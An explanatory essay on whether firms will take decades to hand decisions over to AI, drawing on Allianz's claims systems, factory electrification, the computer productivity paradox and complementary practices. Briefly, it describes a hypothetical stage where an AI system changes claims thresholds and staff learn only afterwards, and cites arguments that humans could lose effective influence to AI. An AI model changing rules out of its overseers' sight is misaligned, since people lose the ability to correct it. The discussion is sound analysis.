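# Will Firms Take Decades to Hand Over to AI? Diffusion Lags, Organizational Change and AI Agents

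## The argument for a slow handover and the terms it uses

A firm hands over to artificial intelligence (AI) by passing its tasks, and then its decisions, from people to AI systems until AI runs most of its functions. Two kinds of system matter most at present. Large language models are programs that learn from a lot of text and can read, write and answer questions. AI agents use these models and software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human input. Some economists and computer scientists expect the handover to take decades, because earlier technologies of similar reach paid off only after firms had reorganized around them. Others expect it within years.

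The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, attributes the sharp differences between forecasts to several unknowns, among them how fast AI improves, how fast it spreads through the economy, and how well firms and workers adapt to it. The argument for a slow handover rests on the last two, so a person can accept it and still expect AI to improve very quickly.

If the handover takes decades, owners, employees and legislators have time to choose and revise which decisions people keep. If it takes years, competition may determine the outcome before they can choose. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that firms with strict human oversight would lose out to firms that cede control, that regulation may lag behind, and that the loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible.

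### Four stages in a claims department

An insurer's claims department is a good example because so much of its work is making small decisions under written rules. When a customer reports a loss, someone checks that the policy covers it, looks for signs of fraud, sets an amount, and pays or refuses. Allianz, the German insurer, has described its AI systems in enough detail that only the last of the four stages needs an invented example.

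At the drafting stage, AI prepares material and an employee does the rest. In 2024 Allianz launched such a tool, Insurance Copilot, for car insurance claims in Austria. It summarizes the claim and the contract, compares invoices with the description of the incident, flags discrepancies, proposes next steps and drafts emails. The claims handler verifies the information and makes the final decision.

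At the review stage, AI completes the whole task and a person approves the result. Allianz has worked this way in Australia since July 2025 through Project Nemo, a system that handles claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food that spoils in a power cut. Of its seven agents, a planner starts the process and a cyber agent monitors data security. Others check the policy, confirm the storm, look for fraud and calculate the payout. An audit agent then writes a summary for an employee, who decides whether to pay. The claim reaches that employee less than five minutes after the customer files it, according to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*.

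The employee is making a decision if they open the file and check the weather records, but if they only read the summary and click "pay" two hundred times a day, they have kept their authority and lost most of their influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) raises the possibility that the same could happen to whole societies, with humans keeping formal authority but losing effective influence.

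At the exceptions stage, ordinary cases go through without anyone acting on them. In Allianz's German pet insurance, software reads the customer's invoice, validates fields such as the date and the policy number, compares them with the policy data, and sends cases it is uncertain about to a human expert. The software processed 49.7 per cent of these claims fully automatically in 2025, according to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. It makes a narrow decision, roughly whether a simple invoice fits a policy.

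A firm can move from review to exceptions quietly. In its account of Project Nemo, Allianz insisted that it never automates payout decisions. In March 2026 it said that, for the same kind of Australian claim, potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers. That would be compatible with approvals that nobody looks at. The later wording may just be looser, with no change in practice. But the two arrangements differ by a single human approval, which a manager could drop without buying new software.

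At the rule-setting stage, AI also sets the rules, deciding which claims count as simple, how much suspicion sends a claim to an investigator, and what next year's policy covers and at what price. Allianz assesses the risks of each use of AI from design to decommissioning, and its management dashboards compare the AI's outputs with actual claim outcomes, but it does not describe AI setting the rules. At an insurer that had reached this stage, an AI system would read such dashboards and change the thresholds, and the people left in the department would learn of the change afterwards, if at all.

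A firm can be at several stages at once. Allianz, for example, is at the drafting stage in one line of business and the exceptions stage in another. The description "the firm uses AI to handle claims" is true at every stage, so it gives almost no information about who decides.

### Deployment, adoption, productivity and handover

People who argue about the speed of AI often run four things together. Deployment is making a capability available to users in a product. Adoption is a person or firm starting to use it, however lightly. A measured productivity gain is a rise, in a firm's accounts or a country's statistics, in what it produces from a given amount of labour and other inputs. Handover of decisions is movement along the four stages from drafting to rule-setting. (Diffusion is a wider term than adoption. It covers the spread of a technology through an economy, including how intensively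 people use it and what they change to suit it.)

Deployment can far exceed adoption. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Adoption can also change without new deployment. Allianz designed Insurance Copilot for complex claims, but its staff took it up for simple tasks such as drafting emails. Handover can increase while deployment and adoption stay the same, for example when a manager removes an approval step from a system that everyone already uses. And measured productivity can rise for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a shorter claim form.

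The two that matter most for the slow argument are productivity and handover, and they come apart in both directions.

Suppose an insurer lets AI decide claims for storm-damaged roofs. Each decision used to take a handler an hour and now takes a minute, but the customer still waits three weeks for a builder's quote. The handlers now spend their days on the phone with customers who dispute the AI's refusals. The department has handed over the decision, yet it settles the same number of claims with the same staff. Narayanan and Kapoor report repeatedly finding that the steps AI takes over are seldom the bottleneck, because earlier technology had already sped them up, while the real bottlenecks are hard to remove because of regulation or other outside constraints. They add that in fields such as legal services, competition turns the gains into an arms race. If claimants' lawyers used AI to write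 ever longer letters, an insurer could have AI handle all the correspondence and still settle claims no sooner.

Project Nemo is the opposite case. Seven agents do the checking and a person makes every payout decision, at least on Allianz's first account, and the firm reports an 80 per cent cut in processing and settlement time. *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work*, a trade press article from PYMNTS, reports a similar result at Allianz Partners, another part of the group, where processing fell from days to minutes and people kept the decisions. These are the company's own figures, and they measure time. A claim can spend most of four days in a queue, so a shorter wait need not mean that each handler settles more claims. Allianz says that productivity rose too, but gives no number. A gain is possible under this arrangement. If the agents do an hour's checking and the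 handler's decision takes five minutes, the handler can decide many more claims in a day while still making every decision.

### The four premises

The slow argument runs as follows.

1. Past general-purpose technologies took decades to change production.
2. They took decades because firms had to change many complementary practices.
3. AI needs such changes too.
4. Better AI does not by itself make those changes quicker.

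Therefore the handover to AI across the economy will take decades.

A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Steam, electricity and computing are the usual examples, and the argument for a slow handover relies most on the electrification of factories. Premise 1 is that these technologies have long diffusion lags. A diffusion lag is the time between a technology becoming usable and its effects showing across the economy.

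Premise 2 attributes the lag to complementary practices, each of which is more valuable when the others are also in place. If past technologies spread slowly only because they were expensive to install, there is no reason to expect the same delay for a technology that reaches users over the internet. Automatic approval of pet claims, for example, is worth more to an insurer whose customers upload legible invoices, whose policies are standard enough for software to apply, and whose remaining staff can handle the hard cases. A firm that makes only one of these changes may see little return and make no others.

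Economists had a version of this dispute over computers, whose spread from the 1970s coincided with slow productivity growth in the United States. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and The Path of Measured Productivity Growth* sets out three explanations: statisticians were mismeasuring output, people had expected too much of computers, or firms needed time for learning, further inventions and intangible investment. Intangible investment is spending on process design, training, software and data that builds lasting value but that accountants and statisticians mostly do not count as investment. The paper treats all three effects as likely products of a single transition to a new general-purpose technology. The argument for a slow handover depends on the third effect having been large, because any part of the slow growth that came from mismeasurement is not evidence that firms were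 slow to change.

For premise 3, Allianz's experience points both ways. Allianz retunes Insurance Copilot for each kind of insurance, and scanned documents caused difficulty in health claims. It also introduced new privacy notices for automated claims handling and, for the Australian system, trained employees to challenge the AI's recommendations. Some of this is workflow redesign, which means changing who or what does each step of a process, in what order and with whose approval, rather than adding a tool to the old process. On the other hand, Allianz put Project Nemo into use in under 100 days. Nemo covered one small type of claim and left the final decision to a person, so it is weak evidence of how long a whole department would take. Still, that pace does not, on its face, suggest a change that needs decades, and a defender of premise 3 has to explain why the later steps would be so much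 slower than the first.

Rapid progress in AI puts the most strain on Premise 4. Its best-known defenders, Narayanan and Kapoor, hold that many limits on AI lie outside the systems, so improving the systems cannot remove them. For example, regulators in 12 American states are piloting a tool for evaluating how insurers use AI in claims, fraud detection and underwriting (choosing and pricing the risks they accept). A more capable model would not make that pilot end sooner. The words "by itself" in the premise leave room for better AI to speed up reorganization if managers, regulators and customers let it.

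Someone who accepts all four premises may still doubt the conclusion, for two reasons. First, the premises are about production, while the conclusion is about who makes decisions. Electric motors changed how factories worked without taking over any manager's decisions, so their history is relevant to handover only if we also assume that firms will keep decisions in human hands until they have reorganized. That seems likely where an insurer could lose its licence over a wrong payout, but less likely where a manager under pressure to cut costs can delete an approval step in an afternoon. Where that happens, handover could come well before any gain in productivity. Second, the premises describe change within existing firms, but an economy can also change when new firms take customers from old ones.

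"Decades" is vague, but the forecast can be tested. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an Asterisk article written jointly with their opponents, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if "strong AGI" (roughly, AI that could take over most human work) arrives and firms deploy it within the next decade.

Those who expect a fast handover argue that reorganization need not keep its old pace, because AI agents could redesign the workflows, write the connecting software and test the result themselves. They also argue that some firms have little to reorganize. AI laboratories, where the change begins in the scenario *AI 2027*, and new firms organized around AI from the start have few old processes to undo. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that ordinary firms could adopt AI easily too. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) observes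 that companies hire people all the time, and argues that AI with human-level abilities would be easier to bring in than a new employee, since it could read the firm's files in minutes and the firm could copy a version it had already vetted. He calls the appeal to slow diffusion "cope". In his view, firms had made little use of AI outside programming because the models of the time were not good enough. If so, the slow uptake so far is a poor guide to how quickly firms will adopt models that are.

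## Why electric motors took decades to change the factory

Premise 1 of the slow argument, that general-purpose technologies took decades to change production, rests mainly on one episode. American manufacturers drove their machines with steam and water power in the 1880s and mostly with electric motors by the end of the 1920s, but their productivity rose sharply only in the last of those decades. The economic historian Paul David made the episode a standard reference among economists. His paper *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David 1990) addressed colleagues puzzled by slow productivity growth during a wave of inventions, and offered the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity, as a precedent.

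### From one engine to a motor on every machine

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces the change through the engineering journals and society meetings of the time. Before electricity, a single steam engine or water wheel usually powered a factory. It turned the line shafts, which were iron or steel rods, usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts and pulleys carried the motion from a line shaft to shorter rods, called countershafts, and from there to the machines. To start a machine, a worker pulled a lever that worked a clutch or slid the belt from an idle pulley to a live one.

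Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. Belts ran between floors through holes in the ceilings, and owners often enclosed them in expensive towers because fire could spread through the holes. Overhead belts cast shadows, stirred up greasy dust and left no room for cranes. The whole network turned all day even when few machines had work, and by estimates of the time, turning the shafts and belts alone consumed between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. When the engine or a line shaft failed, a room or the whole factory stopped.

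Manufacturers probably first ran machines from electric motors in 1883. For some years they usually replaced the steam engine with one or more large motors connected to the same shafts, an arrangement called electric line shaft drive. When the engineer F. B. Crocker visited a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms and another drove 500. Power came by overhead wire from a dam upriver, so the mill no longer depended on power made on site, but it still had the belts, the rows of machines and the breakdowns. Switching to electricity often brought little financial gain either. Wengenroth (1993), in *How They Won the Market*, notes that where manufacturers already had steam, electricity could hardly compete on energy costs, and motors had a chance only if they could do something that steam could not easily do.

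In the 1890s some manufacturers adopted group drive, replacing the long shaft with short ones, each with its own motor and group of machines. General Electric's plant at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors spread over perhaps 40 shops. A manager could now stop a department that had no work, or run one overtime without turning the shafts in all the others, and a failure stopped only one shop. The short shafts could point in any direction, so buildings could take new shapes. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Connecticut with shops in six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very difficult to serve with belts from a central shaft. Walls no longer needed holes for belts, and many owners obtained lower fire insurance premiums. Machines that did related work could be placed in the same shop, but the shaft still limited where they could stand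 within it.

Unit drive put a motor on each machine and removed the shafts altogether. Factories could then arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials moved back and forth less. With no shafts or belts overhead, cranes could reach any part of the plant, and there was room for lamps and, in some new buildings, skylights. Roofs no longer had to support heavy shafting, so walls could be lighter, and single-storey buildings with a straight flow of materials became practical. Machines also ran at a steadier speed without belts that slipped. A failed motor stopped only one machine, and a growing firm could add a department without rehanging shafts or halting production.

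Unit drive saved energy, but that was a minor reason to install it. Fuel or purchased electricity made up 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of making a product, and the entire cost of driving the machinery was probably about 5 per cent. Unit drive also needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to meet the peak demand of its own machine. The main benefit was higher output. Crocker, summarizing manufacturers' reports in 1901, said that electric driving often raised production by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These estimates came from firms that had converted and were willing to discuss it at technical meetings, so they probably lean towards the successes.

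### The surge of the 1920s

Electric motors provided less than 5 per cent of the capacity for driving machinery in American manufacturing in 1899, 25 per cent in 1909, 53 per cent in 1919 and about 78 per cent in 1929, according to Devine. These shares include motors that turned old line shafts, and nobody collected comprehensive figures on unit drive. Devine relies on indirect evidence to date its spread to the years after the First World War: engineers were still arguing for group drive in the 1920s, toolmakers were slow to design machines around motors, and cheap power from utilities came late. A further sign is that horsepower per unit of capital in manufacturing rose by more than a third between 1919 and 1929, after hardly changing for thirty years. A switch from group to unit drive would have raised it, because unit drive takes many more motors.

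Productivity in American manufacturing jumped in the same decade. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that measured growth in labour and capital does not explain. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, estimate that it rose from 0.2 per cent a year in 1909–1919 to 5.3 per cent a year in 1919–1929. Over the 1920s manufacturers raised output by about 64 per cent with 5 per cent fewer hours of work and 8 per cent more capital.

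The acceleration was also widespread, occurring in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. The exception was transport equipment, but only because its growth had already been unusually high in the previous decade. The economist Arnold Harberger compared some productivity growth to yeast, which makes the whole loaf rise, and some to mushrooms, which come up in scattered places for unrelated reasons. David and Wright class the 1920s as yeast, which suggests a common cause.

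To find out whether motors were that cause, David and Wright compared industries in an earlier study, *Early twentieth century productivity growth dynamics*. TFP growth accelerated more in industries that had gone further in adopting unit drive. Their proxy for unit drive was the horsepower of "secondary" motors, which drive individual tools and machines instead of replacing the main engine. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, takes the result to imply that unit drive contributed 2.4 percentage points a year to manufacturing TFP growth in the 1920s, a little under half of the total. But a comparison across industries cannot settle causation. An industry with booming sales would have put up new buildings, and unit drive went into new buildings, so some of the 2.4 points may be due to the boom.

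*A Vision of the Growth Process in a Technologically Progressive Economy* goes further against the yeast account. Its new estimates for 1899–1941 cover more sectors and measure the quality of labour better than earlier work did, and they show lower TFP growth. The paper attributes that growth to many diverse sources and rejects the idea that it spread from one dominant technology such as electricity. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because the estimates cover the whole economy over four decades, and manufacturing was perhaps 30 per cent of the economy in the 1920s. Even in David and Wright's result, more than half of manufacturing's growth came from something other than unit drive. Still, the new estimates are a reason to be wary of the common claim that the electric motor explains the growth of the 1920s.

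The timing of the surge is weaker evidence than it looks, since a technology that needed no reorganization at all could also have paid off late. Suppose that a share *s* of output comes from a new method that needs a fraction *a* less input per unit than the old one. If the old method needs one unit of input, the average is 1 − *as*, and TFP grows at the rate at which that average falls:

TFP growth = *a* × (*ds/dt*) ÷ (1 − *as*)

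New methods typically spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, fastest at the halfway point, then slowly again, so *ds/dt* peaks when *s* is one half. The denominator keeps shrinking after that, so TFP growth peaks slightly later. If the saving is a quarter and the curve is logistic, it peaks when *s* is about 54 per cent. David made the same general point, that a cost-saving technology has its greatest effect on productivity growth only after it passes the halfway mark. American manufacturers passed that mark around 1919.

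Replacing engines with motors cannot alone explain the size of the surge. Driving the machinery accounted for about a twentieth of total costs, so even free power would have been worth roughly one year of growth at the 1920s rate. Larger gains had to come from changes that motors allowed manufacturers to make, or from causes unrelated to motors.

### Five causes of the delay

The accounts by Devine and by David and Wright give five reasons why manufacturers waited: expensive and scarce power, old plant that still worked, the time it took to devise better layouts, a lack of suitable machines and skills, and a labour market that changed only with the war.

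For much of the period, manufacturers who wanted electricity had to generate it themselves. In 1909, 64 per cent of motor capacity in factories ran on electricity the factories had generated. By 1919, 57 per cent ran on electricity from utilities. The real price of power fell by only 1.3 per cent a year in 1892–1902, then by 6.8 per cent a year over the next decade and 10 per cent a year in 1912–1920. David and Wright hold that electrification gained real momentum only after 1914–1917, when the regional utilities' rates fell substantially. Politics was part of the reason, since the utilities had largely escaped regulation by town governments and could raise capital for large regional networks. Britain provides a rough test. Parliament set up the Central Electricity Board in 1926, and most of the national grid was built between 1929 and 1933. British manufacturing productivity grew faster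 in 1929–1937 than in 1924–1929, as one would expect if expensive power had been holding it back.

The price of power mattered, even though power was a small part of costs, because a firm that could buy electricity did not need to build its own power station. Many small firms could never have afforded one. They had rented shaft power along with floor space in large buildings, and the utilities made electric drive possible for them for the first time.

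David and Wright give most weight to old plant in explaining the delay before the 1920s. A factory built around shafts might have decades of use left, and replacing it was not profitable while it still worked. Utilities had less success with firms that already generated their own power than with firms putting up new buildings. One shoe factory in Maine kept its electric line shafts until 1962. Japan had less old plant to write off because its manufacturers began to electrify before they had finished mechanizing, and by 1930 its move to the new system of power was more complete than America's. Small motors let Japanese weaving sheds go from hand looms to power looms with only a short period of steam power in between.

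Manufacturers and engineers took time to work out how best to use electric power. In 1891 the engineer H. C. Spaulding was urging manufacturers to use electricity to distribute power inside a factory, when most saw it only as a way to bring power to the building. By 1904 most observers expected unit drive to prevail for nearly all large tools. Yet in 1926 F. H. Penney, an engineer at General Electric, still thought it difficult to say whether group or unit drive was better without knowing all the operating conditions. Some of this caution was reasonable, given what unit drive cost to install. If working out layouts was a large part of the delay, countries that adopted electric power later should have moved faster, because they could copy. Britain did move faster. Its manufacturers had caught up with the Americans in the use of electric power by the end of the 1930s, and David and Wright credit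 this to not having to repeat the pioneer's missteps. British manufacturers also inherited better motors, so imitation can't fully explain their speed.

Machines and skills had to change as well. In 1901 toolmakers did not generally build machine tools to connect directly to a motor, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 per cent of their range. A 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as a trend. Alternating-current motors were cheaper, lighter and simpler than direct-current ones, but varying their speed harmed their performance, so they suited factories better once manufacturers had moved to specialized machines that ran at nearly constant speeds. Many firms also did not know how to use motors profitably. Detroit Edison, a utility, announced in 1905 that it would lend manufacturers motors and provide the engineering free. Later the new factories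 needed workers who could read, calculate and learn a succession of routines. American high schools were producing more of these workers, while Britain's apprenticeships were declining with no adequate replacement. David and Wright offer this as a possible reason for Britain's weaker surge, but the two countries differed in many other ways.

The labour market fits least neatly of the five, because it had little to do with electricity. More than a million Europeans a year emigrated to the United States in the decade before 1914, until the war stopped them and the laws of 1921 and 1924 kept most of them out. Hourly wages in industry, relative to prices, were 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than ten years earlier. Employers raised their hiring standards and kept workers longer, and David and Wright argue that this combined with the new factories, where a careless or absent worker could disrupt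 the whole flow of production. High wages alone were not enough to produce rapid productivity growth. Real unit labour costs in manufacturing rose about as fast in Britain as in America between 1913 and 1924, but British manufacturing TFP then grew at 1.9 per cent a year, far below the American rate. The war may also have postponed American investment in unit drive, since Japan's productivity growth rose much more smoothly.

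None of these accounts quantifies how much each cause contributed to the delay. Power supply and the labour market were outside the factory and beyond a plant manager's control. Old buildings, however, delayed the gains only because the gains required different buildings, so replacing them was part of reorganizing the factory, along with changing layouts, machines and skills. The history of the motor therefore partly supports Premise 2, that past technologies were slow because firms had to change many practices.

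### When the delay began

Electric drive became usable several times over, for different people, so the length of its diffusion lag depends heavily on which date one picks.

| Starting point | Years to 1919, when motors provided over half of factory drive |
|---|---|
| 1883: probable first use of electricity to drive factory machinery | 36 |
| 1892: Westinghouse begins selling the alternating-current induction motor | 27 |
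| 1902–1903: the main components of a universal supply system are in place | 16–17 |
| 1914: utility rates begin to fall substantially | 5 |

The electric motor's usefulness to a printer who needed a few horsepower and clean paper can fairly be dated from 1883 or soon after. Electricity offered little to the owner of a large mill with a good steam engine until cheap current and suitable machines were both on sale. Counting from 1883 makes firms look slow, whereas counting from 1914 suggests that the delay was mostly in the technology and that manufacturers moved fairly quickly once the motor was worth buying. Patel makes a similar argument about AI, that firms made little use of it because the models were not yet good enough. The same evidence shows a longer lag for AI if we count from the first chatbots than if we count from agents that can finish a long task.

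The choice of end point matters too, though less. Motors passed the halfway mark around 1919, but if the innovation that mattered was unit drive, it spread in the 1920s. If we count from any date before about 1900, the change took decades in the American economy as a whole.

### Steam and computers

One technology is weak evidence for a general rule. Crafts compared three using growth accounting, which adds up a technology's contributions to economic growth. These contributions are growth in the equipment that embodies the technology, productivity gains in making that equipment and, where there is evidence, TFP gains among its users.

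| Technology and country | Period | Contribution to growth (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, including railways, in Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.01 |
| | 1830–1860 | 0.26 |
| Electricity in the United States | 1899–1929 | 0.56 |
| | 1919–1929 | 0.98 |
| Information and communications technology in the United States | 1974–1990 | 0.69 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.79 |
| | 1996–2000 | 1.86 |

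The numbers are rough. Statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality, which raises computers' estimated contribution, and nobody has done so for steam engines or motors. Crafts, however, chose figures for the older technologies that probably overstate electricity's contribution over the full thirty years.

Steam took longer than electricity to matter economically. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but steam's contribution to British growth remained tiny until after 1830, when most of it came from railways. This is good support for premise 1 but does little for premise 2, because, as Devine points out, factories that changed from water to steam needed nothing like the redesign that came with motors. Steam spread slowly because water power stayed cheaper for most users for a very long time and engines improved little between 1800 and about 1840. A technology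 can therefore take decades to matter even when firms have no difficulty reorganizing, so the slow argument cannot rest on the assumption that every past lag was organizational.

Computers made economists interested in electric motors. In 1987 the MIT economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," which became known as the Solow paradox. TFP growth in the United States fell from about 1.4 per cent a year in 1929–1966 to 0.04 per cent a year in 1966–1989, while firms were filling their offices with computers. Part of the gap may be mismeasurement, but Crafts thinks most of the paradox came from unrealistic expectations. Computers, software and communications equipment together earned only about 3 per cent of national income in 1974–1990, too small a share to change overall growth much. By his accounting, they were already contributing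 about as much as electricity had in a comparable early phase, but the firms using them had not gained the extra productivity that factories had obtained from unit drive.

David's own explanation for the missing part is organizational. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and The Path of Measured Productivity Growth* describes how the personal computer replaced single-purpose machines, such as the dedicated word processor, but was only added alongside the mainframe. Many personal computers were used to imitate the mainframe's old terminals. Staff made better-looking letters and reports, but each letter involved more choices, file standards and support calls. Firms tended to start with whatever was easiest to organize. David likens this to group drive, in which manufacturers added motors to their factories but kept the shafts.

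Productivity growth revived in the late 1990s, about a quarter of a century after the introduction of the microprocessor. TFP growth outside the production of computers and chips added 1.13 percentage points a year to American growth in 1996–2000, against 0.51 in 1974–1995. The revival resembled that of the 1920s, and Crafts thought that some of it probably came from firms that had reorganized around computers, though he cautioned that it was too soon to separate this from the effects of the boom. *Fourth industrial revolution and productivity growth* (2021) calls the revival brief and describes productivity growth slowing again across the developed world in the early twenty-first century. The surge of the 1920s, by contrast, began an era of high growth that David and Wright see as persisting into the 1970s. The computer's history shows that a long delay does not guarantee a large or lasting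 gain in productivity.

The economist Jack Triplett disputed the parallel. He argued that the price of computing had fallen so much faster than the price of electricity that the time factories took to adopt unit drive tells us almost nothing about computers. David replied that the gap was smaller than people assumed. One estimate had the real price of computer services falling by 7.9 per cent a year in 1987–1993, against 7.0 per cent for electric power over 1899–1948. Triplett countered that such estimates missed the growing value of the software sold with each machine. David answered that the software had also grown larger and was using up much of the extra speed.

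David also compared the spread of electric motors with that of computers and found similar rates, though he conceded that the similarity was more likely than not a coincidence. The ratio of secondary motors to all factory drive grew by 26.2 per cent a year between 1899 and 1914, and computers' share of the services of business equipment grew by 26.4 per cent a year between 1979 and 1997. The match is less impressive than it looks because David extrapolated the computer figure from 1992 onwards, and because the motor ratio is measured in horsepower while the computer ratio is adjusted for quality.

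His more fundamental reply was that the pace of such a transition depends on how hard it is to change the rest of the production system, not on prices. This may well be right, but it restates premise 2, so it cannot also be evidence for it. And the price and quality of a technology sometimes do set the pace. They did for steam, and expensive power caused part of the electric motor's delay.

David used the motor's history to argue that in 1990 it was still too early to be disappointed in computers. He did not claim that it could predict when computers would raise productivity. The path of productivity, he wrote, depends on future private decisions, public policy and expectations, and the history does not show that a surge must come at all.

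## Why firms must change many practices at once

Premise 2 is that past technologies took decades to spread because firms had to change many practices. Anyone who holds it has to explain why a firm would find it hard to reorganize when its owners would profit from doing so. In the 1990s the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts developed an explanation, the theory of complementary practices.

### The definition

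Two practices are complementary if adopting one raises the gain from adopting the other, or at least does not lower it. For example, a shop gains more from training its staff if it also lets them decide on refunds, and vice versa.

The exact version, after Milgrom and Roberts (1995), in *Complementarities and fit strategy, structure, and organizational change in manufacturing*, compares the same step in two settings. Let *f* be the firm's profit, *x* and *y* the present levels of two practices, and *x′* and *y′* higher levels. The practices are complementary if, for all such levels,

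*f*(*x′*, *y′*) − *f*(*x*, *y′*) ≥ *f*(*x′*, *y*) − *f*(*x*, *y*)

The left-hand side is the gain from raising the first practice after the firm has raised the second, and the right-hand side is the gain from the same step with the second at its original level. A practice that a firm either has or lacks has two levels, 0 and 1. With three or more practices, every pair must satisfy this condition at all levels of the others.

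The inequality compares the two gains but doesn't determine whether either is above zero, so complementary practices may each be beneficial on their own. This happens in a model by Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), who argue in *Position* that adopting AI does not guarantee a productivity gain. In the model, a firm's effectiveness at using AI is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how well its hierarchy lets AI specialists help the people doing the work, and the other measures how well its incentives encourage fair and effective use. If both are 0.5, effectiveness is 0.25. Raising one number to 1 adds 0.25, and then raising the other to 1 adds 0.5. A firm could therefore improve the two one at a time, in either order, and gain at every step, even though they are complementary.

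If a firm's first changes don't lose money, complementarity would speed up the rest, because each improvement makes the next more attractive. The argument that firms will adopt AI slowly requires the first changes to lose money.

### Three practices in a claims department

Suppose an insurer is considering three changes. AI agents would process claims, managers would check a sample of files instead of every file, and the insurer would group staff by type of exception, such as suspected fraud or disputed repair costs, rather than by region. The profits below are invented.

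| Practices in place | Annual profit |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Any one | 90 |
| Any two | 95 |
| All three | 140 |

An insurer might have AI agents process claims, have managers read a sample of files instead of every one, and have each staff member specialize in one type of exception. Each of these changes loses money alone. If agents process claims but managers still read every file, the insurer pays for the software and the files wait for the managers. If managers only sample files while people still process claims by hand, more mistakes reach customers. If staff specialize but claims arrive unsorted, they spend their time passing files to one another. With all three changes, agents settle the ordinary claims, each hard case goes to someone who knows its type, and managers have time to read the sampled files properly.

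The first change lowers profit by 10, the second raises it by 5, and the third raises it by 45. Each change is worth more than the one before, so the practices pass the test.

A careful manager who tries the three changes one at a time will reject them all, wrongly concluding from accurate results that they do not work. Trying them in pairs does not help, because the result is 95, still below 100.

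A typical pilot misleads for the same reason. It introduces agents and leaves everything else unchanged, so any difference must come from the software. This accurately measures what agents add to the department as it stands, which is a loss of 10, but not the 45 they would add if the department had already made the other two changes. A better pilot would make all three changes in one small office. In the trials of two changes at a time, profit would have fallen by 20, to 80, if the changes had independent effects. It fell only to 95, so each change makes the other worth more.

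An insurer that knew these numbers would go ahead even if it had to take the steps in order. If each step took a year, it would lose 10 in the first year and 5 in the second, then recover the loss within five months of reaching 140. But nobody can see the 140 in advance, and a manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit may not want to wait for it. Responsibility is also divided. The technology department buys the agents, the head of claims sets the checking rule, the personnel department draws up the teams, and each change would lose money on its own. According to *The Matrix of Change* in MIT Sloan Management Review, Milgrom and Roberts showed mathematically that interactions like these can make it impossible to bring in a complex new system if every part of the firm decides for itself.

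Complementarity also makes a completed change hard to undo. If the owner later had managers read every file again, profit would drop from 140 to 95, which is less than the department earned before it had any AI. In this invented department, the large gain comes only when managers stop looking at most decisions. Real departments need not work this way. Allianz reported much faster claims processing in Project Nemo while a person still approved every payout.

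### What firms learned from computers

Most of the evidence that real practices interact in this way comes from studies of computers. *Information Technology, Workplace Organization and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 1999) found that information technology (IT) complemented a style of work with broader jobs, more decisions made low in the hierarchy and more self-managing teams, and that skilled workers complemented both IT and this style of work. The published version (2002) added new products and services to the set of complements.

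Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000) argue in *Beyond Computation* that hierarchies were valuable when information was expensive to move and process, because they reduce communication by having each person report to one other instead of talking to everyone. By 2000 the cost of processing information automatically had fallen by more than 99.9 per cent since the 1960s, so it would be surprising if the old arrangements still suited firms.

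They also summarize a survey of about 400 large firms, which asked who made decisions, how skilled the staff were and how much the firm invested in them. In firms that were more decentralized than the median, a given percentage increase in IT went with a 13 per cent larger increase in output, and these firms invested 10 per cent more in IT. Firms in the top half for both IT and decentralization were on average 5 per cent more productive than firms above average in only one.

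The 5 per cent matters because computers and decentralization could be correlated only through managers' temperament, since some managers try every new idea while others try none. If the two practices are complementary, firms that combine them should also perform better, and they did. Better managers could still explain both the practices and the performance. Doms, Dunne and Troske found that plants with more advanced manufacturing technology were often more productive even before they installed it, and Brynjolfsson and Hitt accept that causes probably run in both directions. We also can't learn from a comparison with firms that made one change whether one change is worse than none, as the claims example assumes.

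Brynjolfsson and Hitt compared growth in IT with growth in productivity at more than 600 firms between 1987 and 1994. Over one year, the measured benefits of computers roughly equalled their costs. Over longer periods, the benefits were two to eight times larger, depending on the method. Brynjolfsson and Hitt suggest that the short-run figure is the direct effect of the computers, while the long-run figure includes the effect of the reorganization that went with them. The data span eight years, so the larger returns appeared within seven years at most, though they may have kept growing afterwards. The lag for an individual firm was therefore a matter of years, and any longer lag across the economy would have to come from firms starting late or from gains that the study could not capture.

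The evidence from computers is a better guide to reorganization than to handover. The firms that gained most from computers let lower-level staff make more decisions and looked for more educated workers. According to a study of car repair that Brynjolfsson and Hitt cite, computers replace work that follows rules and complement thinking that does not. If AI agents can also do some of that thinking, firms may still have to reorganize around them, but people could end up making fewer decisions.

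### A plant that ran new machines the old way

Direct evidence that a half-finished change can go badly comes mainly from case studies. *The Matrix of Change*, by Brynjolfsson, Renshaw and Van Alstyne, describes a large maker of medical products under the pseudonym MacroMed. The company invested heavily in computer-controlled manufacturing to offer more variety. It also stopped paying workers by the piece, let them schedule the machines and encouraged more teamwork.

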